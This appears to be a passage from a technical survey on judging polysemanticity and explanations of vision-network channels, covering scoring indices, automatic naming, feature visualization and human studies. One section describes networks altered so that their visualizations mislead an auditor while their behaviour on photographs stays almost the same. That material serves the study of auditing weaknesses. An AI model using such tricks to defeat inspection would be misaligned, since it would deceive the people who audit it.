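A null comparison can only show that a score reflects more than chance. To show that the score measures polysemanticity, researchers need cases where they know how polysemantic each feature is. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* defines polysemanticity exactly for artificial data with known concept directions. A learned feature's score is 1 minus its highest squared cosine similarity with any concept direction, so a feature aligned with one concept scores 0 and one halfway between two perpendicular concepts scores 0.5.

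The same study proposes a way to test measures of polysemanticity when the concepts are unknown. In its theory, tighter limits on error and on the number of active features leave less room for monosemantic features, so a good measure should rate a sparse autoencoder under tighter limits as at least as polysemantic as one under looser limits. None of nine common measures clearly passed this test on autoencoders for the language model Gemma. The most resource-intensive measure, which uses a language model as judge, ordered 89% of pairs wrongly, compared with 50% for guessing. The test may be too strict, because the theory concerns the least polysemantic autoencoder possible under each set of limits. A trained autoencoder may not reach that minimum, so even a perfect measure could get some pairs wrong.

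In *DPMI*, Gupta and Kumar tested another index, which estimates how many groups a neuron's data contain and how much those groups differ. On a controlled toy benchmark with known answers, its rank correlation with those answers was 0.755 and its AUROC was 0.877, ahead of seven other scores. That AUROC is lower than PSI's 0.987 but more informative, because the benchmark tests for polysemanticity itself. In a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, where a mathematical analysis supplied an independent answer, the rank correlation was 0.255, which was highly statistically significant but too weak for judging individual neurons.

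Language models also scored higher on the index than vision models, by 0.8 standard deviations across six architectures. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, a random neuron from a language model would outscore one from a vision model about 71% of the time. This gap shows that language models are more polysemantic only if the index works equally well on words and images.

Researchers could also test a score on channels known to respond to two concepts. To make one, they could take two channels in an image network that people agree are monosemantic, say one for dog faces and one for car wheels, scale them to the same range and add their activations. Scoring many such sums alongside the original channels would give an AUROC for telling channels with one concept from channels with two. They could then weaken one of the two channels until it supplies only five of the top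 50 patches, to find out how rare a second concept can be before the score misses it. Pairing channels for two dog breeds would test whether the score can distinguish a mixed channel from a channel with one broad concept.

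## Naming a channel and testing the name

A polysemanticity score doesn't identify the concepts a channel responds to, so researchers name the channel, usually with software, after a concept such as "cat" or "snow". Naming a channel this way implies that it responds to that concept and little else. This is false for a polysemantic channel, but many of the usual tests of names cannot detect the error.

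### Matching channels to labelled regions

*Network Dissection* names channels with the help of Broden, a collection of images with labels for about 1,200 objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark individual pixels. For each channel, the method finds the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. It enlarges the activation maps to the size of the images and keeps the pixels above the threshold. If *M* is the set of these pixels and *L_c* the set of pixels labelled with concept *c*, the match between them is the intersection over union:

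$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{|M \cap L_c|}{|M \cup L_c|}$$

The channel gets the name of the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a collection has a million pixels, of which cats cover 10,000 and cars another 10,000. Every channel then has 5,000 pixels above its threshold. Three invented channels would score as follows:

| Where the 5,000 active pixels lie | IoU, "cat" | IoU, "car" | IoU, "cat or car" |
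|---|---|---|---|
| All on cats | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half on cats, half on cars | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Half on cats, half scattered elsewhere | 0.20 | 0 | 0.11 |

The channel in the middle row responds equally to cats and cars but gets only one of the two names. Its score of 0.20 doesn't distinguish it from a noisy cat detector, which gets the same score. "Car" also passed the cutoff, but *Network Dissection* keeps only the top-ranked name for its analysis.

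The cutoff is also lenient. With these numbers, a channel counts as a cat detector if 577 of its 5,000 active pixels, or about 12%, lie on cats. Raising the cutoff would exclude good detectors of common concepts. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, even a channel that is active only on that concept can't score above 0.10.

The study's raters checked each name against 15 images that strongly activated the channel, judging whether the name described most of the highlighted patches. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, they accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Because a name only had to describe most of the patches, it could pass even if several showed something else.

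A further experiment supports naming single channels. Randomly rotating the 256 channels of that last layer reduced the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit by 80%, although the rotated layer contained the same information. Single channels therefore match nameable concepts much better than random directions do.

### Names with "or" in them

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) allows names that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The search starts with single concepts and repeatedly adds one concept to each of the ten formulas with the highest IoU. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. The best single concept for unit 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A longer formula that includes baseball fields, tennis courts,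 volleyball courts and other sports grounds has an IoU of 0.17.

Some of this improvement is automatic, because allowing longer formulas keeps all the shorter ones available. The score of 0.099 is still low, so even formulas with ten concepts leave much of the average unit's strong activation unexplained.

A unit with "or" in its name isn't necessarily polysemantic. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged 31% of them polysemantic. Many of the others also had "or" in their names, but the parts were related. For one unit, the search returned "cradle or autobus or fire escape". All three have vertical rails, a concept that Broden doesn't include. The formula shows which labels a unit matches, but a person still has to decide whether those labels have something in common.

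Later work addressed two limits of the method. The first is that the threshold restricts the formulas to the strongest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) finds separate formulas for several ranges of activation. The second is that the search can miss the best formula, because it discards all but a few candidates at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) uses a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula.

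### Names from a larger vocabulary

All these names come from a fixed set of labels. CLIP-Dissect, a method from 2023, needs only a list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English, and a collection of unlabelled images. It records the channel's activation on every image and uses CLIP to measure how well each word fits every image. The channel gets the word whose list of fits best matches its list of activations:

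$$\text{name}(u) = \arg\max_c\; F\big(a_u,\, s_c\big)$$

Here *a_u* is the list of activations, *s_c* is the list of CLIP similarities for word *c*, and *F* is a measure of agreement. The usual choice of *F* uses only the 100 images with the highest activations.

Other methods produce free-form descriptions. MILAN trains a captioning model on descriptions written by people, while Describe-and-Dissect uses one model to describe a channel's top images and a language model to condense the result. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) also gives the describing model a set of contrasting images. Labelling methods selected about 30% more of the model's suggestions when it saw these images than when it saw only positive examples. Contrasting images should help rule out a name that is too broad, such as "animal" for a channel that responds only to pets, but they seem less likely to reveal a second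 concept.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *MICLIP* that these methods use only the input and assume that a higher activation means more of the concept. They train a mapping from a layer's activations into CLIP's space, using both the images and the network's predictions. They test the resulting descriptions on the units of the final classification layer, where the right answer is the class name. Each of those units has one intended concept, so success there is little evidence that the method can describe mixed channels.

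### Testing a name with generated images

Labelled photographs are easy to find for a name like "cat", but harder to find for one like "table-based exercise". *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses an image generator to produce pictures of the named concept. The network processes these pictures along with a control set of ordinary photographs, and two measures compare the activations. The AUC (also called AUROC) is the chance that a generated image activates the channel more than a control image. The mean activation difference (MAD) is the difference between the average activations on the two sets, divided by the standard deviation on the control images.

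CoSy distinguishes correct names from random ones very well. On output units of four classifiers, the true class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random class names had between 0.44 and 0.49. CoSy also tested names for 50 units in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, where the correct names are unknown. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.95 and INVERT, which chooses among dataset labels, averaged 0.96. INVERT selects its names by AUC, so the test favours it. MILAN averaged 0.44, no better than chance. Its names include "nothing" and "white areas", which are hard for an image generator to draw, and this may explain part of the low score.

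A name that describes only half of what a polysemantic channel does can get a nearly perfect score. Suppose a method names channel 1660 "cauliflower". The control set has 50,000 photographs, 50 of them of digital clocks. Even if every clock activated the channel more than every generated cauliflower, only 0.1% of the control images would outrank the generated ones. Ignoring the real cauliflowers in the control set, the AUC would be 0.999. "Digital clock" could score just as well, and neither score would show that the channel also responds to the other object.

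### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues built two tests of the measures from this kind of problem. Both tests start with a unit and its correct concept. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the concept's labels, which imitates a name that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random labels until there are twice as many, which imitates a name that is too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases.

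Suppose a unit is active on exactly 10 of 10,000 images, and these are the 10 that show its concept. Some common measures would change as follows:

| Measure | Correct labels | Half removed | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active images that have the label | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of labelled images that activate the unit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AUC as in CoSy, ties counting half | 1 | 0.9998 | 0.75 |
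| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The AUC barely changes when half the labels are removed, because the five active images that lost their labels are few compared with the thousands of inactive ones.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real units from vision and language models and on idealized ones. They counted how often a measure fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and required this in over 90% of cases in every test. Only five of 18 measures clearly passed. These are some of the results for real units:

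| Measure | Fell with labels missing | Fell with extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Share of active images that have the label | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |
| Share of labelled images that activate the unit | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
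| AUC as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fail |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
| Correlation, half the images from the top | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |

When people look at a channel's top images and ask whether the name fits, they are using the measure that never fell with extra labels. Correlation passes on randomly chosen images but fails when half of the images come from the most strongly activating 0.2%.

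Both of CoSy's measures fail the missing-labels test, and this is hard to avoid with generated images. When CoSy tests the name "cauliflower", only the generated images count as cauliflowers, and any real cauliflowers in the control set count as something else. A measure sensitive to missing labels would therefore penalize a correct name. But Oikarinen and colleagues point out that labels are also missing when a channel responds to either of two concepts and the name covers only one. Because CoSy's measures have to tolerate missing labels, they also miss the second concept. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated images only to check whether the named concept activates the unit, and judging real images separately to find out what else does.

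Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how consistently each measure scored correct names above incorrect ones on units with known concepts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, IoU 0.81 and MAD 0.70. The share of labelled images that activate the unit scored 0.80, almost the same as IoU, despite failing the missing-labels test. Many of the units were outputs trained to detect a single class, so there was often no second concept to miss. The share of labelled images could do much worse as a measure on mixed channels.

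### High scores and weak predictions

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) reports higher CoSy scores for its method than for three earlier ones. The method starts with class names that activate the unit. In each round, a language model proposes a new concept and an image generator draws five pictures of it. The concept's score is the unit's average activation on those pictures. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a summary of the three best concepts, and the method chooses the highest-scoring name.

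They also tested the names without generated images, using a correlation like DUNE's SIM@1, in which SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, judges how well a name fits each photograph. These are the averages over six networks, with 100 units from each:

| Source of the names | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE with a different image generator | 0.93 | 0.046 |
| LINE's starting vocabulary only | 0.90 | 0.045 |
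| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

A correlation of 0.047 means that the name accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation in activation, even though the AUC of 0.95 is close to perfect. The ten rounds of search raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 but barely changed the correlation. Describe-and-Dissect had the lowest AUC in the table but nearly the same correlation as LINE, even though a software bug affected its results on the transformers.

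Comparing correlations within one study is safer than relying on their absolute values. For CLIP-Dissect's names in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, Zaigrajew and colleagues found a correlation of 0.033. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, had found 0.19 with the same kind of test. Oikarinen and Weng first adjusted SigLIP's output to match the probability that a concept is present, which may explain part of the gap. The lists of candidate words also differed. Both studies still found that a single name predicts little.

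One of LINE's examples shows how a search for the best name can discard a concept. For unit 1255 of a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, the best starting name was "pool table", with a score of 0.88, followed by "dumbbell" with 0.72. The language model then proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and became the final name. Later proposals mostly concerned weights and bars. One proposal, "table-based exercise", combined the two concepts but scored only 0.66, less than "pool table" alone. The generator may have drawn that odd phrase badly, but we would also expect a low score if the unit has two separate concepts.

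Joining LINE's three best names for a unit into one description raised the correlation from 0.057 to 0.097 on the ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, while the AUC only rose from 0.97 to 0.98. The extra names evidently described something real about the units, but the AUC was already too close to its maximum of 1 to rise much. Some of the joined names were synonyms, so the gain doesn't measure how many units were polysemantic.

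Testing several names per unit also requires a stricter baseline, because one of them will often fit by luck. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each unit of a language model five descriptions. The best of the five had an average AUC of 0.85, but the best of five descriptions taken at random from other units still reached 0.65.

### Below the top images

A name that fits all of a channel's top images can miss whatever activates the channel less strongly, and methods that cluster those images have the same limitation. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a channel's effect the top images account for. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. The 100 images with the highest activations accounted for more than the 0.2% of a channel's total effect expected if every image mattered equally,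 but still only 1.5% on average and 2.0% in the last stage of the network. The top tenth of the images accounted for 31%. The total adds up the sizes of all changes, so many tiny changes can outweigh a few that decide a prediction.

The images lower down can also show something different. Channel 136 in the last stage of ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. An invented channel of this kind shows how the choice of threshold can decide the name. Suppose it responds strongly to all 400 snow scenes in a collection of 50,000 images, and half as strongly to all 1,600 pictures of dogs:

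| Images counted as active | IoU, "snow" | IoU, "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% (250 images) | 0.63 | 0 |
| Top 4% (2,000 images) | 0.20 | 0.80 |

At the usual 0.5% threshold, the channel is named "snow", and all 250 images counted as active fit the name. Generated snow scenes would also activate the channel more strongly than nearly all control images. Yet of all the images that activate the channel at any level, four-fifths show dogs.

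Oikarinen and Weng avoid the threshold by describing a channel as a weighted sum of concepts, each multiplied by the estimated probability that it is present. They choose the weights to predict the activation on all images, not only those that activate the channel most strongly, and test them on held-out images. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, these descriptions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.12 for *Network Dissection* and 0.09 for MILAN. Even so, a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation. A channel can also need a longer description without being polysemantic. Channel 140 needs several terms because it responds to different kinds of bird at different strengths, but most people would still call it a bird channel.

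Uniform top images show only that a channel's strongest responses share a concept. This is also true of channel 136, so such images are not enough to call a channel monosemantic. Gupta and Kumar's polysemanticity index has the same limit because it uses only the 50 strongest patches. To show that a channel is monosemantic, a researcher would need to show that one name predicts its activation across randomly chosen images, which SIM@1 is meant to measure, and that adding an unrelated second concept doesn't noticeably improve the prediction on new images. The low correlations leave most channels undecided by that standard, because a poor prediction could mean that the channel responds to other concepts, that its concept has no good name, or that the model judging the images is unreliable.

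*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) expresses some of this uncertainty by repeating the naming on resampled sets of images. It returns a set of possible concepts that contains the true one with a guaranteed probability. The guarantee assumes that there is one true concept. A set containing both "digital clock" and "cauliflower" would describe a channel like 1660 better than either name alone, but a user who read it as a list of rival candidates would mistakenly try to rule one out.

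## Pictures of what a channel prefers, tested on people and on altered networks

Naming methods can only find concepts that are in a vocabulary or that a language model proposes. Feature visualization avoids this limit by producing a picture instead of a name. An algorithm starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise a chosen channel's activation. A person then interprets the picture, which is meant to show what the channel prefers.

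### Optimizing an image

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. At each step, the algorithm calculates how the activation would change if each pixel changed slightly, then moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it. For a channel, the target is usually the average activation over all positions. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the general problem as

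$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; L(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

where *L* is the target activation, *R* is a penalty on unnatural images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Without any penalty or other constraint, the result is mostly fine-grained noise that activates the channel strongly but never occurs in photographs. *Feature Visualization* traces part of this noise to layers that skip positions or pool them, because these layers create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Researchers suppress it in three main ways, which they call regularization:

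| Regularization | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency penalty | Blurs the image at each step, or penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels | Also removes real edges |
| Random transformations | Shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step | Deeper networks need more and larger transformations |
| Learned prior | Searches only among images that a generative model can produce | Makes it unclear what came from the channel and what from the generative model |

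MACO, the method of Fel and colleagues, uses a stricter constraint. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine stripes. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. In modern networks, the method of *Feature Visualization* puts much more strength into the fine waves than photographs do. MACO fixes all the magnitudes at their average over ImageNet and optimizes only the phases, φ:

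$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\!\left[L\big(\tau(\mathcal F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\right], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_x\,|\mathcal F(x)|$$

Here *r* holds the fixed magnitudes, the inverse transform turns the waves back into an image, and τ is a random crop with added noise. The method fixes the magnitudes because, in experiments, people recognised objects mainly by phase.

When Fel and colleagues used MACO to generate pictures for the classes of a ResNet, six other classifiers correctly classified 82–97% of them, compared with 20–64% for the older method. On one transformer, however, the random crops and noise that made the pictures more realistic lowered the target activation from about 12 to 5. A channel for fine, regular stripes may also be hard to show, because its ideal image would concentrate its strength in a few frequencies. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an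 informative picture may need to depart from the frequencies of natural images.

### One picture for two concepts

A single picture of a polysemantic channel can mislead by blending the channel's concepts or by showing only one of them.

The invented channel for cats and cars shows why blending happens. Its activation was 2.5 for both a cat on a lawn and a car. An image with cat eyes, whiskers and shiny metal in the same window, and no grass, would produce 2.4 + 1.0 + 3.0 − 0.5 = 5.9. The optimization therefore favours a metallic cat that no photograph contains. A person who saw only this picture might look for something cats and cars have in common.

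*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) gives possible examples from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Pictures optimized for one channel mixed eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur, while the channel's top dataset images showed dogs, cats and bears. The study treats the channel as polysemantic, though "animal" would also describe it. For another channel, the pictures showed butterfly-like shapes or noise that changed with the random seed. The activations reached 14.3 and 11.7, far above the channels' normal ranges of 3–5 and 2.5–3.5, so the optimization succeeded in activating the channels even though the pictures did little to explain them.

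The optimization can also settle on one concept, because it moves towards a nearby local maximum. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) started the optimization from blends of two photographs of the same class, such as a close-up of ostrich heads and a distant view of ostriches on a plain. The result usually showed one kind of scene rather than a mixture. If a channel's picture shows only cars, a reader cannot tell from it that the channel also responds to cats.

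Their remedy was to produce a separate picture for each group of images that activates a unit. They used a version of AlexNet, and for a hidden unit the method works as follows:

1. Collect the 1,000 images or patches, out of 50,000 images, that activate the unit most.
2. Reduce each one's activations in the layer to two numbers, so that similar images lie close together on a map.
3. Divide the map into clusters with k-means, usually ten.
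4. Average the 15 images nearest to each cluster's centre, and start the optimization from this blurry average instead of from noise.

For a unit that classifies grocery stores, this method produced separate pictures of rows of produce and of a storefront. It worked less well on some hidden units. The picture for one looked like a turtle combined with a scuba diver, and that unit's top images also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the clusters were impure or that the unit represents something broad, like "something underwater". Two attribution methods didn't show which explanation was right. For other units, starting points as different as a photocopier and a truck led to the same yellow dog.

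Like the later method of O'Mahony and colleagues, this one can be misled by irrelevant backgrounds. Also, a unit that responds to peppers is not polysemantic just because ten pictures for it show peppers of different colours.

The pictures that revealed cats, foxes and cars in unit 55 of InceptionV1 came from a simpler approach. *Feature Visualization* optimizes several images together and adds a term that rewards differences between them. For each image, the method measures how strongly every pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions, then penalizes images with similar measurements. This term can add unrelated details, such as eyes, so variety among the pictures doesn't prove that a channel responds to several concepts either.

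Splitting the channel first can also help, as the clearer MACO images for the subunits of channel 1660 suggested.

### Can people predict what activates a channel?

If a picture explains a channel, it should help people predict which photographs activate it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on channels throughout InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They introduced the two-choice task that researchers later used to test learned directions. Participants used nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images to pick which of two new photographs activated the channel more strongly. The references were either images optimized with the method of *Feature Visualization* or ordinary photographs.

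The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with optimized references, well above chance, and 92% of the time with photographs. On correct trials, they answered 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 participants also favoured photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels picked for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than random ones. When participants saw one strongly activating image and no weak ones, accuracy fell to 65% for an optimized image and 73% for a photograph.

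These results are evidence that people can predict some of a channel's behaviour, but not that the channel has one meaning. If the nine photographs show clocks and cauliflowers, a participant can still match a new clock to the clocks. Optimized images might do worse on such a channel because they leave out a concept. If the optimized images showed only clocks, and half of the test photographs showed cauliflowers, a participant who recognised every clock and guessed on the rest would score 75%.

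*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) reports a harder test, in which participants predicted how covering a patch of a photograph would affect a unit. They were right 68% of the time with optimized images and 60% with no reference images. Other kinds of reference image helped about as much. These results weaken the argument in *Feature Visualization* that optimized images separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it.

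MACO did better on a similar task. The 174 participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and guessed which one a unit would respond to more. MACO's pictures helped them significantly more than the older method's, which did not help significantly more than having no picture. But the study used only output units, each trained to detect one class, so it provides little evidence about polysemantic channels.

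A newer method, *VITAL* (2025), includes hidden neurons in its study of 58 people. Participants judged how well the generated pictures matched photographs that strongly activated the neuron. In another test, which was multiple choice, VITAL's pictures did best. The matching task measures resemblance to the photographs, so a picture could do well on it without showing which part of them activated the neuron.

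### Larger networks and harder questions

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same two-choice task to compare nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. About 30 people saw each unit. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

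The study did not find clearer units in larger networks, even though these have more room to give each feature its own unit. Accuracy with photographs was around 80% for all nine networks, and none was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Photographs were also more helpful than optimized images in every network where the researchers tested both.

The 80% accuracy depends on testing people with extreme images. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two ResNet-50s with less extreme photographs, such as those at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, but kept the same references. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were optimized images. People had therefore learned what activates a unit most strongly, but little about its weaker responses.

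Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the less extreme photographs might show a different concept, which would make the harder test unfair. They argued against this, citing activations that had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. But a histogram of activations doesn't show what is in the images. Channel 136 of ResNet-50, for example, responds most strongly to snow and less strongly to dog-like animals, and the two ranges of activation could easily merge into one smooth curve. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from polysemantic units.

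Participants could also choose correctly by ruling out the wrong photograph, as in the tests of learned directions. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this shortcut in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's activation range. These images should reveal almost nothing about what the unit prefers, but participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

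With the usual references, the earlier study reported 83% for the ResNet and 80% for the transformer. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the transformer is easier to interpret. That conclusion depends on how one corrects for the baselines. Suppose participants either understand a unit and answer correctly, or use the shortcut and score at the baseline. The networks would then be practically tied, with participants understanding the unit in (83 − 60)/(100 − 60), or about 58%, of trials for the ResNet and about 57% for the transformer.

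For their main study, Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task. They showed 377 participants a MACO picture, nine photographs and heatmaps for a sparse autoencoder feature, then asked them to click where the feature would be active in a new photograph or to describe the feature in words. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median clicking score ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a transformer trained with labels. Yet participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, which varied most from person to person. Confidence is therefore poor evidence that a picture has explained a feature. The study covers only transformers and doesn't separate the effect of the MACO picture from that of the photographs.

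### Replacing the participants with a formula

Tests with people are slow and expensive. In a small study by Chiaburu and colleagues, participants needed an average of 25 minutes for two features. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000.

In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the two-choice task. Their Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) uses DreamSim, an image-similarity model adjusted to match human judgments. For each of the two test photographs, the method subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating references from the average similarity to the strongly activating ones. Call this difference Δ₊ for the photograph that strongly activates the unit and Δ₋ for the other. The predicted chance of a correct answer is

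$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\alpha\,(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big)$$

and the MIS is the average of *p* over 20 trials. The researchers set α to 0.16 using human scores for 5% of the tested units.

The printed formula can't be quite right. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so Δ₊ − Δ₋ is at most 4 and *p* at most 0.65, but many reported scores are above 0.9. Dividing by 0.16 instead of multiplying would give plausible values. Under that assumption, here is how the score would treat three invented channels, with all similarities not listed equal to 0.2:

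| Channel | Similarity of the correct photograph to the strong references | MIS |
|---|---|---|
| One uniform concept | 0.6 to all of them | 0.92 |
| Two unrelated concepts | 0.6 to half, 0.2 to the other half | 0.78 |
| One varied concept | 0.4 to all of them | 0.78 |

The score can't distinguish the last two channels because it averages the similarities. It may also be too low for the channel with two concepts, since a person could match a clock to the clocks. But Borowski and colleagues noticed that the channels people found difficult often had varied references.

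The MIS predicts human accuracy well. Across individual units, its correlation with the human scores was 0.80, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that the noise in those scores allows. Zimmermann and colleagues also used it to pick the untested units it predicted would be easiest and hardest, 42 of each in both InceptionV1 and ResNet-50. The average MIS was 0.99 for the easy units and about 0.6 for the hard ones, and the accuracy of 236 new participants was close to these predictions. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers made the predictions before collecting the answers.

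They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with InceptionV1 at the top. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Much of the difference between networks came from their least interpretable units.

Wider layers had higher scores, particularly among convolutional and linear layers. Scores also changed with depth, which tends to vary with width, so a shortage of channels in narrow layers may not be the cause. In a ResNet-50, the average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training data and then declined as accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with complex ones. If so, scores could decline without channels becoming more polysemantic.

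Even before training, the network scored above chance, and its units seemed to respond mainly to colour. A good score therefore doesn't show that the network has learned anything useful, as was also true of the sparse autoencoders trained on random language models.

### Networks altered to mislead

Even a picture that people find clear may not show what activates the channel on real photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues altered networks so that the pictures changed while the networks processed photographs almost exactly as before.

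One alteration adds a component that distinguishes photographs from optimized images and makes a unit respond differently to each. The optimized image for a unit that responds to feathers in photographs can then show a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. Altering all the output units of InceptionV1 this way lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Another alteration adds units that stay at zero on photographs and become active only at the much higher activations that optimization reaches. With these, all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produced nearly the same picture, and accuracy didn't change.

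Both alterations show that a channel can have a convincing picture and still behave completely differently on photographs than the picture suggests. They require access to the network, so they matter to an outside auditor who receives a network from a developer with something to hide. They don't show that pictures from ordinary networks are wrong.

Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They generated pictures for its output classes and compared each layer's activations for these pictures with its activations for photographs. They scaled similarity so that photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. For the first two-thirds of the network, the generated pictures scored near 0. In those layers, a picture generated for a cat class was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity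 rose only in the last third.

They conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. The result is a serious warning, but it doesn't fully establish that conclusion, because the comparison uses all the activations in a layer, including many that may have little effect on the "cat" output. The optimized image and the photograph could differ greatly in those activations and still activate the output through some of the same channels. Comparing contributions, as Dreyer and colleagues did to sort images, would test the conclusion more directly. The experiment also covered only output units, so pictures of hidden channels would need to be tested separately.

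### What a maximum can prove

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a picture could guarantee in theory. Suppose a researcher knows exactly which images produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. Without looking at a new image *x*, the researcher can guess the midpoint and be wrong by at most half the range:

$$\left|f(x)-\frac{f_{\max}+f_{\min}}{2}\right| \le \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

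They proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the two images guarantees a smaller error. The researcher can't even be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. For example, one unit might respond at 10 to nearly every cat, and another might respond at 10 to only one peculiar cat picture, with a minimum of 0 for both. If that picture is the maximum for both units, the researcher can't tell from it whether an ordinary cat will produce 10 or 0. Guarantees are possible only with strong additional knowledge, such as a strict limit on how fast the activation can change between similar images.

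The theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out a guarantee for an unknown network but doesn't establish how often pictures mislead in practice. The same reasoning applies to any short list of example images, including photographs, because a sufficiently flexible function can give any output for images not on the list. Trained networks are evidently more regular than the worst case, since people given optimized images were right 82% of the time in the test by Borowski and colleagues.

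Geirhos and colleagues still recommend the method for exploring a network and suggesting hypotheses, but not for confirming them, and they advise combining it with dataset examples. Fel and colleagues also present MACO as a complement to other methods. For example, anyone can check what the optimized pictures for unit 55 of InceptionV1 suggest by showing the network photographs of cats, foxes and cars.

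Such a check would show what activates the unit, but testing whether the classifier relies on the unit requires a separate experiment, such as ablation.

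## Whether a channel's score predicts what removing it does

Polysemanticity scores, concept names and preferred images describe what activates a channel, not whether the classifier needs it. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about a network's internals into three levels. The first concerns association, such as whether a channel is active when the network answers "clock". The second concerns intervention, or how the answers change on average when the channel is changed. The third concerns what would have happened on one input if the channel had been different. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. The paper is about language models, but the same distinction applies to image networks.

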